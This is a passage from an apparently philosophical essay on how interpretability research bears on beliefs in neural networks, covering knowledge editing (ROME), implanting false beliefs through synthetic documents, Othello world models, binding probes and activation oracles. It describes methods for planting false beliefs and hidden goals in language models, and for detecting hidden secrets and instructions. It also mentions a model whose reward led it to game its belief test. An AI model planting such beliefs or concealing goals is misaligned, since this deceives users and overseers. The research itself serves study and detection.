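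An interpreter can use these limits to decide where to look for a belief, but not to determine which beliefs a model has. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the untrained models had the same structure as the trained ones but couldn't do the task because their weights were different.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some networks store information without anything that corresponds to individual beliefs. They concluded that if human minds work like these networks, beliefs do not exist.

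The argument depends on a condition called *propositional modularity*. On this account, common sense treats beliefs as states that have content, help to cause other attitudes and behaviour, and are functionally discrete. Functional discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one belief while keeping most of the others, and that one belief can cause an action while another, which could have caused the same action, plays no part. For example, a woman who wants milk and stamps may believe that the corner shop sells both, but we can still say that she went there only because of her belief about the milk.

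Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge correctly whether 16 propositions, such as that dogs have fur, were true or false. No weight or group of weights seemed to be its belief that dogs have fur. Every answer depended on weights throughout the network, and those weights also contributed to the other answers. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and no part of the difference seemed to be the extra belief. It also made little sense to ask which stored proposition had caused a particular answer, since the network used all of its weights each time.

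A defender of beliefs could look for them in the activations instead. When the network processes "Dogs have fur", its hidden units form a particular pattern of activation, which might be the belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied that this pattern is temporary, whereas people keep their beliefs when they aren't thinking about them. They didn't think it would help to identify the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern, because that disposition isn't a discrete state that could cause one action rather than another. Their reply works against dispositional beliefs, but it leaves open whether the pattern could be an occurrent belief.

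Spreading information across all the weights may not prevent it from being discrete. Consider a memory with only two weights, 11 and −2. To look something up, we multiply each weight by the matching number in a two-number key and add the products. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 5, meaning Paris. The key for the Colosseum is (0.8, −0.6), which gives 10, meaning Rome.

Eiffel Tower: 11 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = 5

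Colosseum: 11 × 0.8 + (−2) × (−0.6) = 10

Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither weight alone stores the Eiffel Tower's location. Adding 3 to the first weight and 4 to the second makes them 14 and 2.

Eiffel Tower: 14 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 10

Colosseum: 14 × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.6) = 10

The memory now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and still gives the right answer for the Colosseum, even though every weight has changed. This works because the keys are at right angles, so a change along one has no effect on the other. Two weights leave no room for a third key at right angles to both, so if we added a third landmark, changing one answer would affect at least one of the others. Facts in a network can therefore be more or less discrete, depending on how much their keys overlap.

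A third reply is that beliefs don't have to be modular. Dennett looks for beliefs in patterns of behaviour, and Lewis usually interpreted a subject's whole system of beliefs at once. Chalmers also holds that a network can have propositional attitudes without being built around them. But giving up modularity creates a problem for his project of reason logging, which would record the earlier attitudes that led to each new one. A log couldn't record the woman's reason for going to the shop if it makes no sense to ask whether she went for the milk or the stamps.

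### Tracing and editing a fact

Meng and colleagues developed one method for finding which parts of a language model contribute to its recall of a fact, and another for changing what the model recalls. Chalmers illustrates both with the location of the Eiffel Tower.

The researchers find the fact using *causal tracing*, which involves running the model three times. In the first run, the model is given "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris", and the researchers record all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the starting vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but restore the original activations at one position and layer. If "Paris" becomes likely again, those activations carry information that the model uses to produce the answer. The researchers repeat the third run for each position and layer.

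Meng and colleagues applied this method to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the contributions of feed-forward blocks at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

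If that is right, changing one of these blocks should change the fact. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) makes such a change by treating a matrix in a feed-forward block as a larger version of the two-weight memory.

To find the key, *k*, the researchers run the model on short texts that end with "The Eiffel Tower" and average the activations that reach the matrix at the last token of the name. They then search for a value, *v*, that would make the model answer "Rome" if the block produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. Finally, they replace the matrix W with

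W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the desired value minus the value the matrix gives now. C summarises the keys that the matrix receives when the model reads Wikipedia, and including it reduces the edit's effect on other facts. In the two-weight example, the keys are at right angles and have length 1, so C drops out. The update is then (10 − 5) × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the same amounts we added above.

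Chalmers reports that after an edit like this, a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and advises people who want to see it to fly there. In a test on 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the required answer 99.8% of the time.

But the edit doesn't work in reverse. The edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", because the method stores the new location under the key for the Eiffel Tower, which the model doesn't compute when it processes a prompt about Rome. Meng and colleagues point out that changing both directions takes two edits. Chalmers adds that edits can depend on words rather than concepts, since models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

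People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction than the other, so a single failure to recall one in the harder direction doesn't show that a belief is missing. But a person who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would at least recognise it as the answer to a question about towers in Rome. The editing method ROME is better described as changing an association that leads from a name to a place.

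### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this choice matters, using 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce. Researchers normally edited layers 4 to 9 in this model, but tracing suggested that many of the facts were stored in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

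The edits worked anyway. Hase and colleagues measured an edit's success as the rise in the probability of the new, false answer, divided by the largest possible rise. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6, and above 96% at the other layers they tested, except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across edits, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

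The researchers then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In one version, the model read a subject obscured by noise, and the edit had to make it give the true answer. Tracing did help predict success in this version, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

This is less puzzling given that each layer of a transformer adds to a running vector, so an edit to one layer may succeed by adding enough to outweigh what the other layers contribute. Similarly, any sorting office can stick a new address over a parcel's old one, so a parcel redirected in Lyon wasn't necessarily first addressed there. Meng and colleagues had themselves suggested that any of the middle layers could store any fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer *can* control an answer, but it is weaker evidence than it first seems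 about where the model kept the original fact.

The weights may still contain evidence of the edit. ROME changes a matrix by adding multiples of a single list of numbers to its rows, which affects how similar the rows are to one another. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer, and uses the edited weights to identify the type of fact that was changed, such as where something is located. An interpreter who suspected tampering could therefore learn something about a model's history from its weights. Ordinary training adds up very many small changes, so it probably doesn't leave a similar mark for each fact the model learns.

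### Beliefs implanted by documents

Editing targets one association, but researchers can also implant a false claim by training a model on many documents that present the claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method related to ROME.

They used 24 false claims of four kinds and, in most of their experiments, implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B:

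| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously false | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtly false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| False event from before the model's training data ended | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| False event from after it ended | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

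For each claim, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true. Another model used this description to write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they gave the original model the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts, or used AlphaEdit to insert the description one sentence at a time.

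Slocum and colleagues then measured what they call *belief depth*, beginning with how widely the model applied the claim. One claim was that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The last question never mentions baking temperatures, but hotter ovens wear out sooner. Both the trained and the prompted models often applied their implanted claims in tasks like these. The edited models mostly didn't. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one short answer with another and isn't designed to insert a whole story.)

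Next, the researchers tested whether the model maintained the claim when challenged. They told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Trained and prompted models responded differently. A prompted model first said that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers asked what was false in that answer, it replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, so it had evidently kept the correct information. The trained models maintained most of their implanted claims and often tried to convince the opposing model.

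Longer reasoning made little difference. When a second model, Qwen3-32B, reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, it rarely reversed its position during the reasoning (10% of the time or less). As a third measure of depth, the researchers trained probes on the models' activations. The probes could still distinguish implanted claims from genuine knowledge, except for the most plausible claims.

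The trained beliefs were least robust when the claims were obviously false. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Across the 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer was a good predictor of how well the training would work, with an r² close to 0.6 on most measures. Training a model to believe obvious falsehoods also required more varied documents. For a false claim about a programming convention, the model's agreement rate fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers replaced the 40,000 documents with repeated passes over 2,000.

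For these results, an AI judge compared each answer with the true and false accounts, and the researchers left out ambiguous cases on several of the tests. A model could often become vague under pressure without lowering its score on those tests.

When the researchers trained a model on paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions about as well as a model trained on varied documents, but it applied the claim less often in indirect tasks. Training on varied documents also produced beliefs that didn't depend on the language of the question. A model trained only on English documents gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

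### Training a model to pretend

Some of Slocum and colleagues' experiments help to separate belief from supposition. The researchers began every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened only the obviously false beliefs. The model could recognise the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but it still absorbed the more plausible claims.

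The result was different when the researchers began the training conversations by telling the model that the claims were false and that it should act as if they were true. When they removed this instruction after training, the model no longer showed any sign of the false belief. They suggest that the training affected how the model plays a role, but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction had a weaker effect when they put it at the top of documents.

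An interpreter can't tell what a model believes from the sentences in its training data alone. The model may learn to assert a claim generally or only when instructed to pretend, and the interpreter can find out which by testing it without that instruction.

Training on documents doesn't always produce something as general as the belief about cakes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed what the models said when asked directly about these subjects, but not their behaviour on downstream tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. These subjects involve attitudes more than single facts, though, and a lower opinion of factory farming doesn't imply one particular answer to most questions, whereas a false oven temperature has a definite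 place in a recipe.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that the main difficulty is measurement, because language models have belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs. The model that used the inverse cube law in one task and rejected it in another fits this description. The cake model fits it less well, because it used its new temperature in such different tasks.

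### One model for thousands of false facts

Training a new model for each claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead tried to make a single model believe any claim they put inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each claim in the tag before its document, then tested it on claims it had never seen.

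An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. The original model usually failed because it said where the claim came from. On simple questions, it passed 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000.

In some cases, the new model applied the claims about as often as models trained on each claim separately, but it was more likely to back down when a user challenged it. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using claims without mentioning their source. This improved its scores, but they warn that it also made the scores harder to trust, because the reward trained the model to do what the test measured.

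The structure of a transformer helps to explain what the researchers achieved. When they train a model on documents about cakes, the claim about oven temperature is stored in the weights, so it is available in every later conversation. In the model with the tag, the weights contain a general disposition to treat tagged claims as known, and the claim itself is in the context. Without the tag, that model has no reason to say that cakes need 450°F. The two models might give the same answers throughout one conversation, but only the first would repeat them in a new conversation where the user hadn't supplied the claim.

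Sutradhar and Roger also found that implanting a belief by training a model on a single false claim can change how it judges unrelated things. They asked models whether things were real or fictional, including places from well-known stories and names the researchers had invented. Models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling the difference, while the model with the tag kept most of this ability.

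### What a successful edit shows about a belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon compared two networks whose weights differed throughout, so it was hard to say what the extra belief consisted of. Editing makes the comparison easier because researchers start with one network and know exactly what they changed. Slocum and colleagues trained their models with *adapters*, which store the changes separately from the original weights. A developer can attach the adapter to give the model the false belief about cakes, and detach it to restore the original model.

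This comes close to functional discreteness, since the model gains one belief and keeps most of the others. But the new belief is separate because the researchers added it separately. The model learned its original belief, that cakes bake at 350°F, during pretraining along with everything else it knows, and no separate adapter contains it.

A belief added by training can come up in conversations where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the disease ALS, could mention the drug when a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Ordinary beliefs don't usually come up this way. Mixing web pages into the training data and marking the training documents with a special prefix reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

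Whether a change to the weights works like a belief doesn't seem to depend on the size of the change. ROME makes a rank-one change to one matrix. Slocum and colleagues also got strong results from rank-one adapters, although these needed ten passes through the documents instead of one. The training objective may matter more. ROME optimizes for the right answer to a particular prompt, while training on varied documents rewards changes that help in many contexts.

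A single edit to the weights is therefore good evidence of a dispositional belief when it changes many answers that depend on the same proposition. Block's machine doesn't meet this standard, because changing one of its entries affects only one conversation. The cake model meets it well. The edited Eiffel Tower model meets it partly, because its travel advice changes along with its answer about the location, but its answers about Rome's towers don't.

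These tests examine a belief's effects, but on Lewis's view its typical causes matter too. A belief about oven temperatures should come from evidence about baking and respond to new evidence. ROME writes an answer into the weights without giving the model any evidence. Training on documents is closer to ordinary learning, since a person who had read thousands of consistent reports would also believe them. Slocum and colleagues count resistance to counterarguments as a sign of depth, but a model that kept its belief whatever evidence it received would be less like an ordinary believer. A useful further test would be whether the cake model gives up its belief in response to good reasons but not bad ones.

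The method also depends on knowing which proposition to test. In the experiments on implanted beliefs, the researchers knew this because they had chosen the claim themselves. Chalmers points out that causal tracing examines one fact at a time, so it can't produce an open-ended log of what a model believes. It also doesn't yet apply to desires, although researchers have used training on synthetic documents to help build models with a hidden goal.

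Finally, a model can keep an old belief after learning one that contradicts it. The physics model relied on the inverse cube law in its calculations but could still recognise the law as false. Lewis described something similar in himself in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him in different situations, and that he never used all three beliefs together. We can likewise describe the physics model as having one fragment that guides its calculations and another that guides its criticism. If an engineer asks it to calculate a satellite's orbit, it will probably use the wrong law, even though it could find the same mistake in someone else's work.

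## What activations show about represented situations

The physics model with the implanted inverse cube law has the same weights whether it is calculating an orbit or criticising someone else's calculation. Its activations change with every token, so an interpreter who wants to know how a network represents its current situation has to examine them. She also needs a way to check what she decodes, which is hard for most conversations because nobody has a list of what the model ought to be representing. Researchers have therefore studied small artificial worlds, such as board games, whose true state they know at every moment.

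### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a square can switch between black and white many times in one game.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "E3", and learned to predict the next one. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5 made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

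The researchers then tested whether the state of the board could be read from the activations. They used an ordinary program to work out from the moves whether each square was empty, black or white, and paired these answers with the network's activations at the same point in the game. They trained probes on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes that were themselves small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer.

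This result needs a control because the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and calculate the board from activations that encoded only the moves. To rule this out, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. That probe was wrong about 25% of the time, so most of the original probe's success came from what the network had learned.

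They also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. If E6 was white, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for E6 changed to black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

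Chalmers distinguished two sources of content, information and use, and here both indicate that the activations represent the state of E6. The activations correlate with that state, and changing them changes the predicted moves in the way a different disc on E6 should.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained to identify black and white.

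The choice of categories affects what a linear probe can recover. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black if *m* × *t* is +1 and white if it is −1. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them, so recovering the colour requires a nonlinear probe, even when the activations encode both numbers perfectly.

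The new categories also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues could switch a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the residual stream. This left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Some attention heads (the separate parts of an attention block) attended only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's.

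Both descriptions of the board carry the same information once we know whose turn it is, so an interpreter has to choose between them. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, which makes it look rather like grue. Someone who preferred the contents that seem most natural to a person looking at the board might well choose black and white. But the rules of Othello treat the two colours alike, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. The better description is the one that matches how the network uses the information. (Even "mine" may suggest too much, since the network predicts both players' moves and isn't on either side.)

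The network doesn't always need its representation of the board to predict a move. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, it often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the represented board still changed the network's predictions in these positions, leaving only 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to use several methods at once, and a log that listed the state of the board as the reason for every late move would sometimes be incomplete.

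The result holds across several model designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

None of this shows that the network represents *discs*. A panel of 64 lamps that followed the same rules would produce the same lists of moves, and training on those lists could produce the same weights. On an externalist view, the activations are about Othello only because the training data came from Othello games.

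### Probabilities of a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board, so Othello can't show whether a network has intermediate degrees of belief. Testing this requires a world in which even a perfect observer would be uncertain. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used hidden Markov processes, which move at random between unseen states and produce visible letters with probabilities that depend on those states.

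One of their processes has three hidden states, which we can call A, B and C after the letter each tends to produce. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. It then produces the letter of its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

Suppose an ideal observer starts with a credence of one third in each state and sees the letter A. Her credence in state A rises to 0.85, and her credences in B and C fall to 0.075 each. When she next sees a B, she first allows for a possible change of state. The probability that the process is now in state A is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725. She then multiplies each state's probability by the chance that that state would produce a B, and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1.

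| Step | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible change of state | 0.7725 | 0.1138 | 0.1138 |
| Multiplied by the chance of producing B | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| Divided by the total, about 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

She now thinks B the most likely state, but the earlier A keeps her from being confident.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter and gave it no information about the hidden states. For every possible sequence of up to ten letters, they calculated the ideal observer's three credences and recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final residual stream. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those 64 numbers that came closest to the credences.

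Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The ideal observer's points form a fractal, and so did the points that the researchers decoded from the network's activations. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they paired the activations with the wrong credences, the decoded points all collapsed towards the centre of the triangle, so the regression wasn't producing the fractal on its own.

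A language model's probability for the next token is not automatically a credence, as a second process illustrates. The process repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Someone who knows that the first bit was 0 and someone who knows that it was 1 will both consider 0 and 1 equally likely for the second bit. But their credences about the hidden state differ, so they will make different predictions for the third bit once they have seen the second.

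The network treated these two situations differently, so it represented more than its next prediction. Distances between the decoded points closely matched distances between the ideal observer's credences (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between the next-bit probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31).

This is the clearest case so far of something like a credence in activations, because we know what the credence should be after each piece of evidence. It also resembles Lewis's model, in which new evidence should move Karl into a state with an updated probability function. But Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the decoded probabilities to make its predictions, so their evidence is more about what information the activations contain than about how the network uses it. Also, infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same letters. They compared the network with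 a minimal process, and an interpreter who chose another would describe the network's credences as being about different states.

Shai and colleagues cite later work that replicates the result in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the random-bits task perfectly without representing the credences linearly, so good predictions alone don't show that a network has this kind of representation.

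The processes also had only three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. For a realistic game or for natural language, an ideal observer's credences would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could store them only in compressed form. Nobody could calculate those credences to compare them with what the network stores, either.

### Information that only the probe combines

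In the random-bits network, no single layer contained the credences in a form that a linear probe could read. Probing recovered them only when the activations from all the layers were joined into one vector. This suggests that the representation is spread across the layers, but the probe may be combining information that the network itself never brings together.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) studied two older models, BART and T5, on short stories about small worlds. Linear probes on the models' representations could recover the current properties and relations of the things described, such as what a chest contained. Editing those representations changed the generated text in predictable ways. These results could mean that language models keep a record of the situation and update it with each sentence.

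In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that describe seven boxes and then change their contents, for example by putting a watch into Box 1 and removing a jar from Box 2. Each text ends with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained some probes on the activations at the last word to identify which box each object was in, and others to identify only whether it was in the box named in that phrase.

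CodeLlama-13B apparently gathers the relevant facts when it reaches the question, instead of keeping an up-to-date record of all the boxes. Probes for every box should have worked if the model kept such a record, but their accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. Probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, where chance was 0.5. The model doesn't seem to work through the changes to the queried box one at a time either, since the researchers found no sign of its earlier contents in earlier layers. BART and T5 process a passage in both directions, which may partly explain why their results differed.

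When the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model attaches a tag to the jar that makes "jar" a less likely answer to a question about any box. The tag doesn't represent that the jar is no longer in Box 2. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of mistake, confirmed that the model made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

A powerful probe trained on the activations for the whole text might learn to follow every change and list the contents of each box perfectly. But the probe would have computed that list itself, because the model would not have combined the information until someone asked.

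A simple probe is safer in this respect, but it can miss information that the activations contain. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) searched a vision model's summary of a picture for information about which colour went with which shape. Quadratic probes, which can multiply pairs of activations, did almost as well as deep networks with three million parameters. The paper concludes that most of this information takes a quadratic form. An interpreter who used only linear probes might have wrongly decided that much of it was missing.

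### Binding Greg to Italy

A model that processes "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." has to connect Greg with Italy and Laura with Peru, which researchers call *binding*. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that the activations for "Greg" encode both Greg and a tag, and that the activations for "Italy" encode both Italy and the same tag. To answer a question about where Greg lives, the model would find the country with his tag.

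Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these tags to read whole propositions from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their method produces LivesIn(Greg, Italy) in several steps:

1. A name probe examines the activations for each token and finds "Greg" and "Laura".
2. A country probe does the same and finds "Italy" and "Peru".
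3. For each country, the method measures how closely its tag matches the tag of each name.
4. It pairs the country with the best match and adds the relation, which is always LivesIn for a country.

The tag occupies only part of an activation vector. If tags had only two numbers, Greg's might be (1, 0), Laura's (0, 1) and Italy's (0.9, 0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives Italy a score of 0.9 with Greg and 0.2 with Laura, so the method pairs Italy with Greg.

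To find the tags, the researchers moved the tags of both people to a point halfway between them, and did the same for the countries. The model's answers about who lived where were then no better than chance. Next they looked for directions that restored the right answers when they changed a name and a country together. The 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, were enough. When the researchers swapped the activations along these directions between two people, the model also swapped their countries in its answers. This shows that the model uses the tags, and that the connection isn't an artifact of the probe.

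Each passage in the main test gave two people's countries, jobs and favourite foods, six propositions in all. The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on new ones, on short stories, and on the stories in Spanish. They counted how often the method got all six propositions right. They also calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions on both the decoded and the true lists divided by the number on at least one. If one of the six decoded propositions is wrong, five propositions are on both lists and seven are on at least one, so the index is 5/7, or 0.71. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly.

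| Passage | All six right: probes | All six right: asking | Jaccard: probes | Jaccard: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The results depend heavily on the binding step. When the researchers replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the Jaccard index on the templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the score for assigning half of the facts to the wrong person.

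The probes were most useful when the model gave false answers. Starting the passage with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" made the model's answers much less accurate but had almost no effect on the decoded propositions. Feng and colleagues conclude that models can represent a passage correctly and still answer questions about it incorrectly. But they counted a proposition as true if it matched the passage, so a model that understood the passage without believing any of it could produce the same result.

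The method is also limited to the names, countries, jobs and foods on its lists. It infers the relation from the type of word, so "Greg has never been to Italy" would probably produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy) too. In a passage about three people, the matching scores didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

Any method that relies on one kind of tag has trouble with longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine models handle texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model might find that pie is in the second clause and return the person in that clause. It might also search for the person connected with the word "pie", or follow a pointer straight to "Ann". They swapped activations between pairs of texts for which each method would give a different answer.

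All three methods contributed. In a test with 20 groups of three connected items, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. A mathematical model combining all three methods had 95% agreement with the networks' output probabilities. So even for a simple proposition about Ann and pie, an interpreter may have to look for several kinds of connection. Researchers are still trying alternatives to Feng and colleagues' method. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains a map from the activations for a word such as "female" to a number that identifies which person it describes.

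### Lists of active concepts

A probe finds only what researchers train it to find, and the training requires examples with known answers. These are easy to produce for Othello but hard to produce for ordinary conversation. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids part of this problem because researchers don't choose its categories in advance. It is a small network that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original vector from that list. Researchers hope that each number will correspond to something a person can recognise.

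Chalmers discusses a 2024 study in which Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did much of the interpreting.

One unit responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it, and was most active only when the bridge was present. Beckmann and Queloz point out that these responses don't show whether the unit represents the bridge or merely correlates with it. The researchers' intervention helps to answer this. When they fixed the unit at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

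We could produce a log of concepts by recording which units are active at each token. This would be a useful record of a model's subject matter, but not a thought log. A list containing only *kill* and *humans* doesn't distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans", and adding a unit for negation doesn't solve the general problem. "Kill the robots, don't kill the humans" and "Kill the humans, don't kill the robots" would activate the same units, because they differ only in what the negation applies to. Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with binding probes, but thinks much work remains.

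Some units don't correspond to concepts. The same autoencoder had a unit that became active when the model was sycophantic. A person can flatter her boss without thinking about flattery, and the model may have been sycophantic without representing sycophancy. A unit that responds to unsafe code might instead represent a whole proposition, that this code is unsafe. The list of active units doesn't show which of them correspond to concepts, propositions or character traits.

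### Decoders that answer in sentences

A more recent approach lets the interpreter ask questions about activations in ordinary language, a task called *LatentQA*. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose models for this task. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with further training. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one recorded activation vector to the residual stream at each placeholder, scaled to match the magnitude of the vector already there. The oracle then answers the question as it would answer one about a text.

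The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first kind, the oracle had to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone the model had been told to adopt. In the second, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the third, it had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

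The concern that a probe might compute an answer itself applies fully to an oracle, because an oracle is a capable language model. It might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer by reading comprehension, without finding anything the other model had concluded. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this risk by testing oracles on secrets that weren't in the text. For one test, they used models trained to help a user guess a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had never received activations from models with this kind of extra training.

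The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. On models that followed secret instructions hidden in code, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. In another test, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. It could identify that the training involved risky financial advice, even though the prompt had nothing to do with money.

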